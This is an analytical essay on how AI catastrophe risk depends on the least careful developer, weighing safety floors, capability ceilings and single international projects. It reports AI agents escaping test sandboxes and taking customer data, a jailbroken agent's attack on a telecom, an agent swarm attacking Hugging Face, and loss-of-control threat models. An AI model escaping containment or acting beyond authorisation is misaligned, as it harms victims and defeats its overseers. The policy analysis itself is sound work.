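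In another comment, Scher makes a different argument against relying on defence. He expects superintelligent AI to produce about 100 years of technological progress in five years, including many lethal technologies, and defenders would have to cope with all of them. If there were ten such technologies and each defence had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance of all ten working would be only about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each defence would have to be about 99% reliable.

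Scher's candidates include nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, nanobots and false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would destroy everything it reached. Some of these may be impossible. Nuclear weapons show that people can survive a technology they can't physically defend against, because governments fear retaliation. But Scher counts a few very close calls, and a misaligned AI might not fear retaliation.

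The urn argument also has a weakness, because a single project can draw more than once. If one project trains five new systems in a row, it takes as many draws as five projects that train one each. Merging projects reduces the danger only if the merged project doesn't use its extra resources to train more systems. Scher wants people to inspect each AI carefully, use the good ones for alignment research, and train no more until they are confident of the result. Most of the safety in that plan comes from going slowly. A government could require several projects to go slowly too, though one project would be easier to stop.

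### Different threats, different rules

The chance of stopping a bad outcome depends heavily on what the danger is, so AI risk as a whole is unlikely to follow one rule.

| Threat | Rule that seems to fit | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Weakest-link, among the few most capable developers | A long lead would make it winner-only; AIs that could contain a rogue system would bring it closer to best-shot |
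| Biological attack | Weakest-link, among all models capable enough to help | Better vaccines, or tighter control of dangerous materials |
| Cyber-attack | Closer to a sum, because victims suffer separate losses | An attack on something that everybody depends on would make it weakest-link |
| Model theft | Weakest-link, among developers with similar models | If one developer were far ahead, only its security would matter |
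| Accidents caused by haste | A sum of competitive pressure, which raises every developer's risk | Limits on speed that bind all the competitors |
| War over AI | Weakest-link, among a few governments | Agreements that each side can verify |

An AI that escapes its developer's control can cause a global catastrophe only if it can overcome everyone who tries to stop it. At first, only the most capable systems are likely to manage that. The winner-only rule also requires the first developer's lead to put the others out of contention, and the leads on Epoch AI's index, often only months or even weeks, are too short to count on that. Several developers would probably reach a dangerous level within months of one another, and a failure at any of them could cause a catastrophe. Developers further behind would pose the same risk later, unless someone had built a defence by then.

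Biological misuse is the clearest weakest-link case. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can try one model after another, so refusals from four models achieve little if a fifth with weaker safeguards helps. The risk is higher than the formula for independent risks implies, because accidents happen at random while attackers look for the weakest safeguards. But the fifth model matters only if it is capable enough to help, and the attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill.

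The gap between open and closed models therefore limits the time to prepare defenses. If a closed model becomes able to give serious help with a biological weapon, and open-weight models stay about four months behind, anyone with suitable hardware could have a similar model about four months later and remove its safeguards. Governments could use those months to prepare vaccines and make suppliers check orders for dangerous genetic material, but they would have to be ready to start at once. The average gap can also mislead, because an open-weight model might catch up faster in biology than in general ability.

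Attackers can also choose which model to use for a cyber-attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes a campaign against a telecommunications company and 13 organisations it hosted. The attacker's agent used a DeepSeek model, and researchers who found the agent's records saw no refusals in them. The article doesn't say whether the researchers confirmed the agent's claims with the victims.

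But people can defend themselves against cyber-attacks in a way they can't against a pandemic. The agent got in through a software flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in August, so an up-to-date system would have blocked that attack. Each victim is like the islander who can build a dyke around his own land. Total damage depends on the number of attacks and on how many organisations have protected themselves, so it is closer to a sum than a minimum. That would no longer hold if one attack could bring down a power grid, or a supplier whose software runs almost everywhere.

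Model theft is also a weakest-link problem. Scher points out that companies differ in how much they care about security, and that the less careful ones are easier to steal from. In his invented figures, three projects are more likely than one to lose a model, but the figures assume that the three have similar models, which he calls a bad assumption. A thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one available for free. If that difference is four months of progress, the theft matters less than if the company had a much better unreleased model.

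Racing mostly worsens the other dangers by raising everyone's chance of an accident. War is different because a single government can start one. A safety floor for companies would do little to prevent war, and an exclusive project could make it more likely if another government feared that the winner would dominate the world. The companies are also becoming more involved with the military. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

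### Where the known failures came from

The best-known failures of 2026 came from companies with better reputations than the safety laggards. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases in July and August in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left their test environments and reached real organisations' systems. In the Future of Life Institute's July safety ranking, Anthropic came first, OpenAI second and Meta fourth. If the laggards were the main danger, most of the known failures might be expected to come from them.

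Capability probably explains part of this. An agent must be quite good at hacking to break out of anything, so a company with a weak model can be careless without causing this kind of incident. That supports the idea that the risk of loss of control depends at first on the most capable developers, including those that take more care than most.

The record, however, overrepresents companies that test their agents heavily and disclose what they find. Heavy testing creates more chances for something to go wrong and makes a company more likely to notice when it does. Suppose a secretive company had five incidents and each had only a 10% chance of being found and disclosed. There would be a 59% chance that the public heard about none of them. The lack of similar reports from xAI or DeepSeek is therefore only weak evidence that they had no such incidents.

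Even the published reports leave out a lot. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, so the collection probably misses some incidents from the most recent months. Only 24% of the reports fully explained the cause, and only 12% (about seven) gave the exact model and version. These records are too incomplete to calculate a reliable failure rate for each developer.

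In the incidents at all three companies, the agents were supposed to be inside a test environment. Cross also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. If the same 8% chance applied independently to every run, ten runs would give a 57% chance of at least one such action. A large developer may run thousands of tests, so even a careful one has many chances for such an action to occur.

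If developers shared a weakness in how they test agents, their failures would be more likely to coincide, which would reduce the advantage of closing projects. The weakness would also be a good target for a safety floor, because regulators could require all developers to improve isolation at once. An exclusive project would still need to test its agents, so it would have to solve the same problem.

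A safety floor that applied only to large AI companies would not have covered an October incident in which an agent took customer records from WorkOS, an American software company. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher had been testing the agent's hacking skills and later told WorkOS that it had escaped by accident. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that WorkOS and an independent investigator checked the researcher's evidence and confirmed that this agent was responsible. How the agent escaped was still not public.

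The agent ran on ARTEX, a framework for testing computer security. Bot Mutiny had already reported deliberate attacks that used the same framework. Anyone with a capable model and a suitable tool can become a weak link, so a safety floor may have to cover what developers let users do as well as how developers run their own tests.

None of these incidents came close to a global catastrophe. They are evidence that capable agents get out of control fairly often, even at developers that take safety more seriously than most. They provide much less evidence about whether the world could contain a far more capable system. At WorkOS, an employee noticed unusual activity five days after the first break-in and the company closed the gap, but by then the agent had finished copying the data. That slow response was good enough when the loss was a set of customer records, but it would be useless against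 an AI that could do irreversible damage in a day.

### Which developers take the least care

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, regularly publishes a comparison of developers' safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their risk assessments, safety plans and openness. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

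Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also led the previous edition, in which all the others received a D or D-. The order below them changes quickly. Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while Mistral entered the ranking in last place. A government that chose one laggard to help could easily find that another company had become the weakest link by the time the help arrived, whereas a safety floor doesn't require it to guess which company will be weakest.

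The failing companies come from the United States, China and France, so a floor that covered only one country's companies would miss those in the other two. The institute advises DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to publish a full safety framework. It found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Even a basic requirement to publish a plan and employ people to carry it out would therefore make some developers change, though nobody knows how much it would lower their risk.

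The grades reward companies for publishing information and do not estimate the chance that a company causes a catastrophe. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral said the assessment did not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models. A secretive company might be safer than its grade suggests, but outsiders could not tell. The evidence also stops on 3 June, so the grades don't account for the summer's incidents.

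Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also make downloadable models, and all three were in the bottom half of the ranking with Mistral. Preventing misuse therefore depends partly on the least careful developers staying behind in capability, and a lag of a few months gives little protection.

No company scored above C- for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The top companies therefore don't prove that a careful developer is safe enough. If their own risk is high, raising everyone to their standard would still leave the world in danger, and any one of them could be a poor choice to run an exclusive project.

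The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents these changes as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

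Such conditions can create a weakest-link problem, because the least careful developer then influences how careful the others are. In the five-developer example, lowering E's risk to 10% added 19.5 points to the world's chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose that A and B had let their risk rise from 5% to 10% because E was careless, and would go back to 5% if E improved. The world's chance would then start at 35%, and the same improvement at E would add 23.5 points.

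## What advocates of standards and of a single project assume

A company that will pause only if its competitors do has a reason to ask for a common rule, and in November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for one. Others want to concentrate effort in a single project instead. Advocates of both approaches leave some of their assumptions unstated.

### Why OpenAI wants its competitors to stop too

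In a post of 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise it as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Before passing each step in capability, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, attributes the proposal to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders.

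Much of the stated case for shared standards is that careful developers fall behind without them. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards.

This is an argument about racing, and it works under all three rules. Suppose that A, one of the two most careful companies in the five-developer example, pauses while the others carry on. The changes in this table are invented:

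| Rule | What A's lost ground might lead to | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | A cuts precautions to catch up, and its risk rises from 5% to 10% | Chance of safety falls from 39% to 37% |
| Best-shot | A's chance of protecting everyone falls from 20% to 10% | Chance of protection falls from 33% to 25% |
| Winner-only | A's chance of winning falls from 20% to 10%, and E's rises to 30% | Chance of safety falls from 84% to 80.5% |

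Someone who rejects the weakest-link rule can therefore still want common standards, to keep a careful company from losing customers. A standard for that purpose only has to bind the company's close competitors. Preventing a catastrophe under the weakest-link rule requires a standard that also binds an open-weight developer several months behind and a military project that sells nothing.

OpenAI asks "every frontier lab" to commit, which fits the first purpose better than the second. The post includes no penalty for a company that refuses. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had stated OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules based on capability, with state laws filling the gap until Congress acts. National rules could bind OpenAI's American competitors, but they would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the United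 States.

OpenAI doubts that good safeguards will always be enough. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so it wants a limit on capability as well as a safety floor.

Unlike a floor, a ceiling lets other developers catch up with the leaders, who have to stop when they reach it. Epoch AI's average gaps suggest that open-weight and Chinese developers would catch up within months if the leaders stopped today. If each developer at the ceiling had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would be about 97% with three developers but only about 90% with ten. The ceiling would therefore have to be low enough to be safe with many developers at it. The leader would also lose its lead, which anyone who believes in the best-shot rule would want it to keep.

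### A ceiling that somebody has to measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed such a ceiling eight days earlier. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he wants developers to stop at a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. They might first have to develop an alternative to the present method of searching a model's reasoning steps for signs of unwanted behaviour.

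Pachocki and OpenAI both suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text. Lower is better. OpenAI published the logarithm of its models' perplexity on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of L means that the model gives the correct next token an average probability of

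e^(−L)

where the average is a geometric mean. That makes 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks that new abilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, though he doesn't know what they would be. He isn't proposing that range as the ceiling.

Pachocki's plan depends on a measure that rises as any company's models become more dangerous, and he recognises that perplexity alone isn't enough. Companies use different data, so their perplexity figures aren't comparable. A company can also make a model much more capable after its initial training without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. He therefore wants to combine several measures.

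A ceiling also reverses companies' usual incentive to have their models score well. A company could lower its model's score by picking test data that the model predicts poorly, or by holding back improvements until after the test. The least careful developer has the most reason to do this, so someone independent would have to choose the data and run the test.

Pachocki seems to accept that today's precautions are inadequate everywhere. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede 'cautela extrema' com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026) reports that he wrote in an earlier essay that no company, including his own, had satisfactorily solved the safety problems a developer should solve before making its models larger. On that view, bringing the laggards up to the leaders' standard would not be enough, and a stop for everyone makes more sense. He also expects that AI may help find better training methods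 as early as 2027, after which models could improve faster than the techniques for supervising them.

### Amodei's three reasons for slowing down carefully

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more explicit weakest-link argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). During a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Because milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, he asks every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own.

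That makes any frontier developer a possible source of catastrophe. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also expects good AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI, which is closer to best-shot reasoning. He insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which assumes that it matters a great deal who does.

A person can believe all three, but they point to different policies. The first is a reason to slow everyone down. The second is a reason for careful companies to stay at least level with careless ones. The third means that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

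Amodei tries to combine them in what he calls a "race to the top". A successful company that takes care can attract staff and publish its safety methods for others to copy. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that the phrase does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

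This works only if rivals care what Anthropic's recruits and customers think. The leading American companies probably do, since they hire from the same pool. A Chinese company or a military laboratory has much less reason to, and such developers are also the hardest to bring under a safety floor. Amodei admits that the method works best when Anthropic is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

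Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A common limit on the pace of development tends to preserve the leader's position, whatever the leader's motives. It could still be a good rule, but rivals have a reason to distrust it if Anthropic designs it.

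Amodei's November proposals would put much of this into law. He lists five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the government could block models it considered unsafe, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

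The wait has to be shorter than the American lead over China. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, and Chinese developers didn't wait, a six-month lead would last for two or three generations of models. The real loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. But the plan works better if China slows down too, or can't catch up.

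The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's support for restricting China's access to advanced chips, protecting models from theft, and stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs without permission. He also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China. The restrictions may give China a reason to negotiate, or they may convince it that the safety talks are a way to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that, after the September essay, the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's development. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

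American law may be easier to change than either government's view of the race. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist it.

Some advocates think no safety standard would be enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". The dispute is largely about how much risk remains after a developer has done everything right. If a fully compliant developer of superintelligence still had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a world with three such developers would have a 51% chance of avoiding one. If each developer's risk were 2%,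 that chance would be 94%. However, a ban would need to cover developers as widely as a safety floor, since it does nothing about a developer that ignores it.

### Proposals that remove the rivals

The same worry about careless rivals leads other people to want a monopoly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one for a group of mostly rich democracies, modelled on Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to build AGI and ban all other frontier training on their territory.

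The draft treaty, which also appears in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, would set a threshold of 10²⁷ training operations. A member could train a model above that threshold outside the project only with the project's permission, and only if inspectors could check that the model wasn't learning to do a meaningful share of AI research by itself.

Advocates of a single project favor a monopoly mainly because it would remove links. With no close rival, the project could pause for a few months at a dangerous stage and guard its models more easily. But it would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to be "decisively ahead" of anyone outside. That lead is meant to let the project go slowly, and it would not protect anybody from a dangerous AI that an outsider built later.

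How long the project's lead would last depends partly on how fast training costs fall. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a rival that spent a tenth as much as the project would match it two years later, and one that spent a third as much would match it after about a year. A rival that increased its spending in response would catch up sooner. The larger training runs would also bring AGI forward, which the proposal's author would "gladly" accept in exchange for more control over when to stop.

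The project depends on a bargain to stop outsiders from training frontier models. Countries that agree not to train them would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models, and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all trade related to AI. The members would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because the author assumes the United States wouldn't accept China in that role. The author concedes that this project is less likely to include China than one under the United Nations would be, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. China's absence would be a large gap in a monopoly meant to remove weak links.

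The proposal would also work only if the United States accepted limits on its power and kept to them. It would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to use a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block one. To discourage the United States from taking over, every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could disable the data centres, and the model's weights would be split into encrypted parts held in different countries. The author thinks the United States might well refuse the switches, and suggests letting each founder control only its own chips instead.

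The author has become more hesitant about the proposal since first writing it, because the author now thinks it more likely that AI research won't speed up as dramatically as many expect once AI does the work, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either outcome would weaken the case for a monopoly, because the project would have less need to pause suddenly and its rivals would be less dangerous.

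An earlier plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, goes further. The consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Every other developer would face a global moratorium, though work on narrow AI could continue. This is a fully exclusive project, and if it worked, few alternatives would do better under the weakest-link rule. But they deliberately leave aside whether governments could agree on the moratorium and how they would enforce it, and most of the plan's benefit depends on agreement and enforcement. The plan also requires the consortium to be careful enough that having one developer is safer than having many.

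OpenAI's 2018 Charter offered a voluntary way to get part of the same result. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI said it was worried about a race late in AGI's development that left no time for precautions.

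One company keeping that promise would achieve little if the others kept racing. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, five teams had an 80% risk of disaster, and one team's departure would lower that risk only to 75%. The Charter's promise also works only if the companies agree on who is ahead and who is careful. When leads last only weeks, two companies could reach the trigger at almost the same time, and each could reasonably expect the other to give way.

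OpenAI's November post instead favours an industry in which many companies succeed, and rejects a race with a "sole winner". The Charter dealt with the danger of a late-stage race by having a company drop out, while the post tries to make the race safe enough for every company to stay in. This approach depends much more on the safety standard, because each company that stays is another whose safety measures could fail.

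### Proposals that rely on a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He expected the United States government to bring the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028. A comfortable lead over China would let that project slow down and work on safety when its systems became dangerous. The United States could then offer other countries a share of the benefits and try to stop the technology from spreading.

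Inside the United States, this plan resembles an exclusive project. Internationally, it relies on best-shot reasoning, since one country's success would protect everybody. The plan therefore assumes that the lead is long enough, that the government will use it up on safety, and that the winner will protect other countries instead of ruling them. The first assumption looks weaker than it did in 2024, because an average lead of seven months over Chinese models may be too short to make a powerful system trustworthy and then protect anyone else.

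In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, with long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The money would go to several companies, so the proposal is closer to backing a national industry than to creating a single project.

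The recommendation depends on the belief that the United States will be safer if it gets AGI first. That could be true even if the rest of the world gained nothing, in the way that the Strategic Defense Initiative seems to have been a public good for the United States but not for NATO. Under the weakest-link rule, the programme could easily do harm, because it would speed up several developers at once and give China a reason to hurry.

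The original Manhattan Project is also a poor precedent for a lasting lead. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 that it had built with the help of stolen designs. A four-year lead in AI would be far longer than any company or country seems to have now. But even four years didn't lead to international control of nuclear weapons, which the United States proposed in 1946.

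### When one plan contains both

Some plans combine standards with shared development. Ho and colleagues describe four possible international institutions that governments could combine in different ways.

| Institution | Precedent | What it would do | Rule it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate panel | Build scientific agreement on the risks | None directly, but it would help developers see how much care is enough |
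| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps inspect | Weakest-link |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Give more countries access to advanced AI | None directly |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Bring leading researchers together to work on safety | Best-shot |

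Advocates of standards make a weakest-link argument that AI built in one country will affect all the others, so a state can't manage the risk by regulating only its own developers.

The standards and the Safety Project support each other because the standards could require any method the project found. The Commission would also help, since the experiment by Carlsson and colleagues suggests that groups do much better when they know how much is enough.

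The Collaborative fits less well. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the same AI can be useful and dangerous, which may limit how widely the Collaborative could share it. Giving away model weights would create new developers for the standards organisation to monitor. The Collaborative could avoid most of this by running the models itself and selling or donating access, but recipient countries would then depend on it. Some might prefer to build their own models, and a regime that had offered access in exchange for cooperation would then have less bargaining power.

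Ho and colleagues also worry that the Safety Project would draw researchers away from frontier companies, where they may be more useful. The five-developer example suggests that the project would probably be worthwhile despite this loss. If losing their best safety researchers raised the risk at A and B from 5% to 6%, the world's chance of staying safe would fall from 39.0% to 38.2%. A chance of about 1.5% of finding a method that cut every developer's risk by nine-tenths, like the one in the earlier example, would make up for that. Even if E refused to use the method, a chance of just over 4% would be enough. The objection is stronger if the researchers can't do good work without the newest models, which companies may be unwilling to share with them.

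Belfield (2024) combines regulation with a joint project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Countries would first regulate their own frontier developers, requiring risk assessments before large training runs and approval before release. An International AI Agency would check these national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also build frontier AI together, in partnership with companies. They would start with a pilot, invest more as it succeeded, merge the remaining projects into it, and then seek agreements with their adversaries.

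The same inspectors could enforce a safety standard and a single project's monopoly, since both require finding secret training runs. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be running undeclared training, and the auditor can detect this without seeing what the chip is computing. Putting the largest training runs in a few well-guarded places would make inspection easier.

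Suppose that in the five-developer example, A to D are in allied countries and E is not. Under the weakest-link rule, a floor alone gives a 65.8% chance of safety, and a competent project that merges A to D but leaves E unchanged gives 57%. Doing both would cut E's risk to 10% and raise the chance of safety to 85.5%.

But the project might make E's government refuse the floor, because it would have to accept inspections and limits while its rivals built the most powerful AI. If E's government would certainly agree to a floor without the project, the combined plan is better as long as there is at least a 31% chance that it would also agree with the project. If the chance is lower, the allies would do better to drop the project and keep the floor. The threat of losing chips makes most countries more likely to agree, though it may have less effect on a country that can make its own.

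If the allies in Belfield's plan seek agreements with adversaries only after merging their projects, those adversaries could spend the intervening years racing. Offering terms before the pilot would reduce that danger, but the allies would have less to offer then.

Somebody also has to inspect the project. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their weapons and do not have to open them to International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, while the other members accept inspections of all their nuclear material. If the allied project had a similar exemption, the most capable AI in the world would be outside the safety floor. Without one, foreign inspectors might learn how to build that AI. The allied governments could inspect the project themselves, but they would then be regulating their own investment.

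All four institutions depend on chips, so they could all fail together. Belfield says his plan assumes that progress will continue to require enormous computing power, which keeps frontier AI in the hands of perhaps five to ten large companies. He expects training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars if trends continue, and accepts that his plan would be much less compelling if this changed because of better algorithms or training across many sites.

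The premise may hold for the newest models but fail for dangerous ones. If costs fall tenfold every two years, a model that costs $10 billion to train today will cost $10 million in six years, which a small company can afford. Belfield intends the computing threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time so that it still covers only a few frontier systems. That keeps the burden on industry low, but it would let a dangerous model fall below the threshold as more people became able to build it. The plan is safest if the world finds a defence against each generation of models before the next group of developers can afford to train them.

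### The premises side by side

In this table, the rule is the one that each proposal's reasoning fits best, which its authors don't always state.

| Proposal | Assumed rule | Premise most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | Mainly an argument about racing, which holds under all three rules | Binding the frontier companies is enough |
| Pachocki's common ceiling | Weakest-link | Developers can measure dangerous capability in one another's models |
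| Amodei's speed limits and legislation | Weakest-link, with some reliance on defence and on who wins | American companies can slow down without losing their lead or China's cooperation |
| Forethought's international project | Weakest-link, with a lead as insurance | Countries outside the project, above all China, will stop training frontier models |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Weakest-link | Governments can enforce a global moratorium |
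| OpenAI's Charter | Mainly an argument about racing | Companies will agree on which project is ahead and deserves help |
| Aschenbrenner's national project | Best-shot | The lead will be long enough to make AI safe and then protect others |
| US-China Commission's programme | Best-shot, at least for the United States | Getting AGI first makes people safer |
| Ho and colleagues' four institutions | Weakest-link for standards, best-shot for safety research | Governments can share advanced AI widely without creating new dangerous developers |
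| Belfield's four institutions | Weakest-link | Dangerous AI will continue to need scarce chips and vast budgets |
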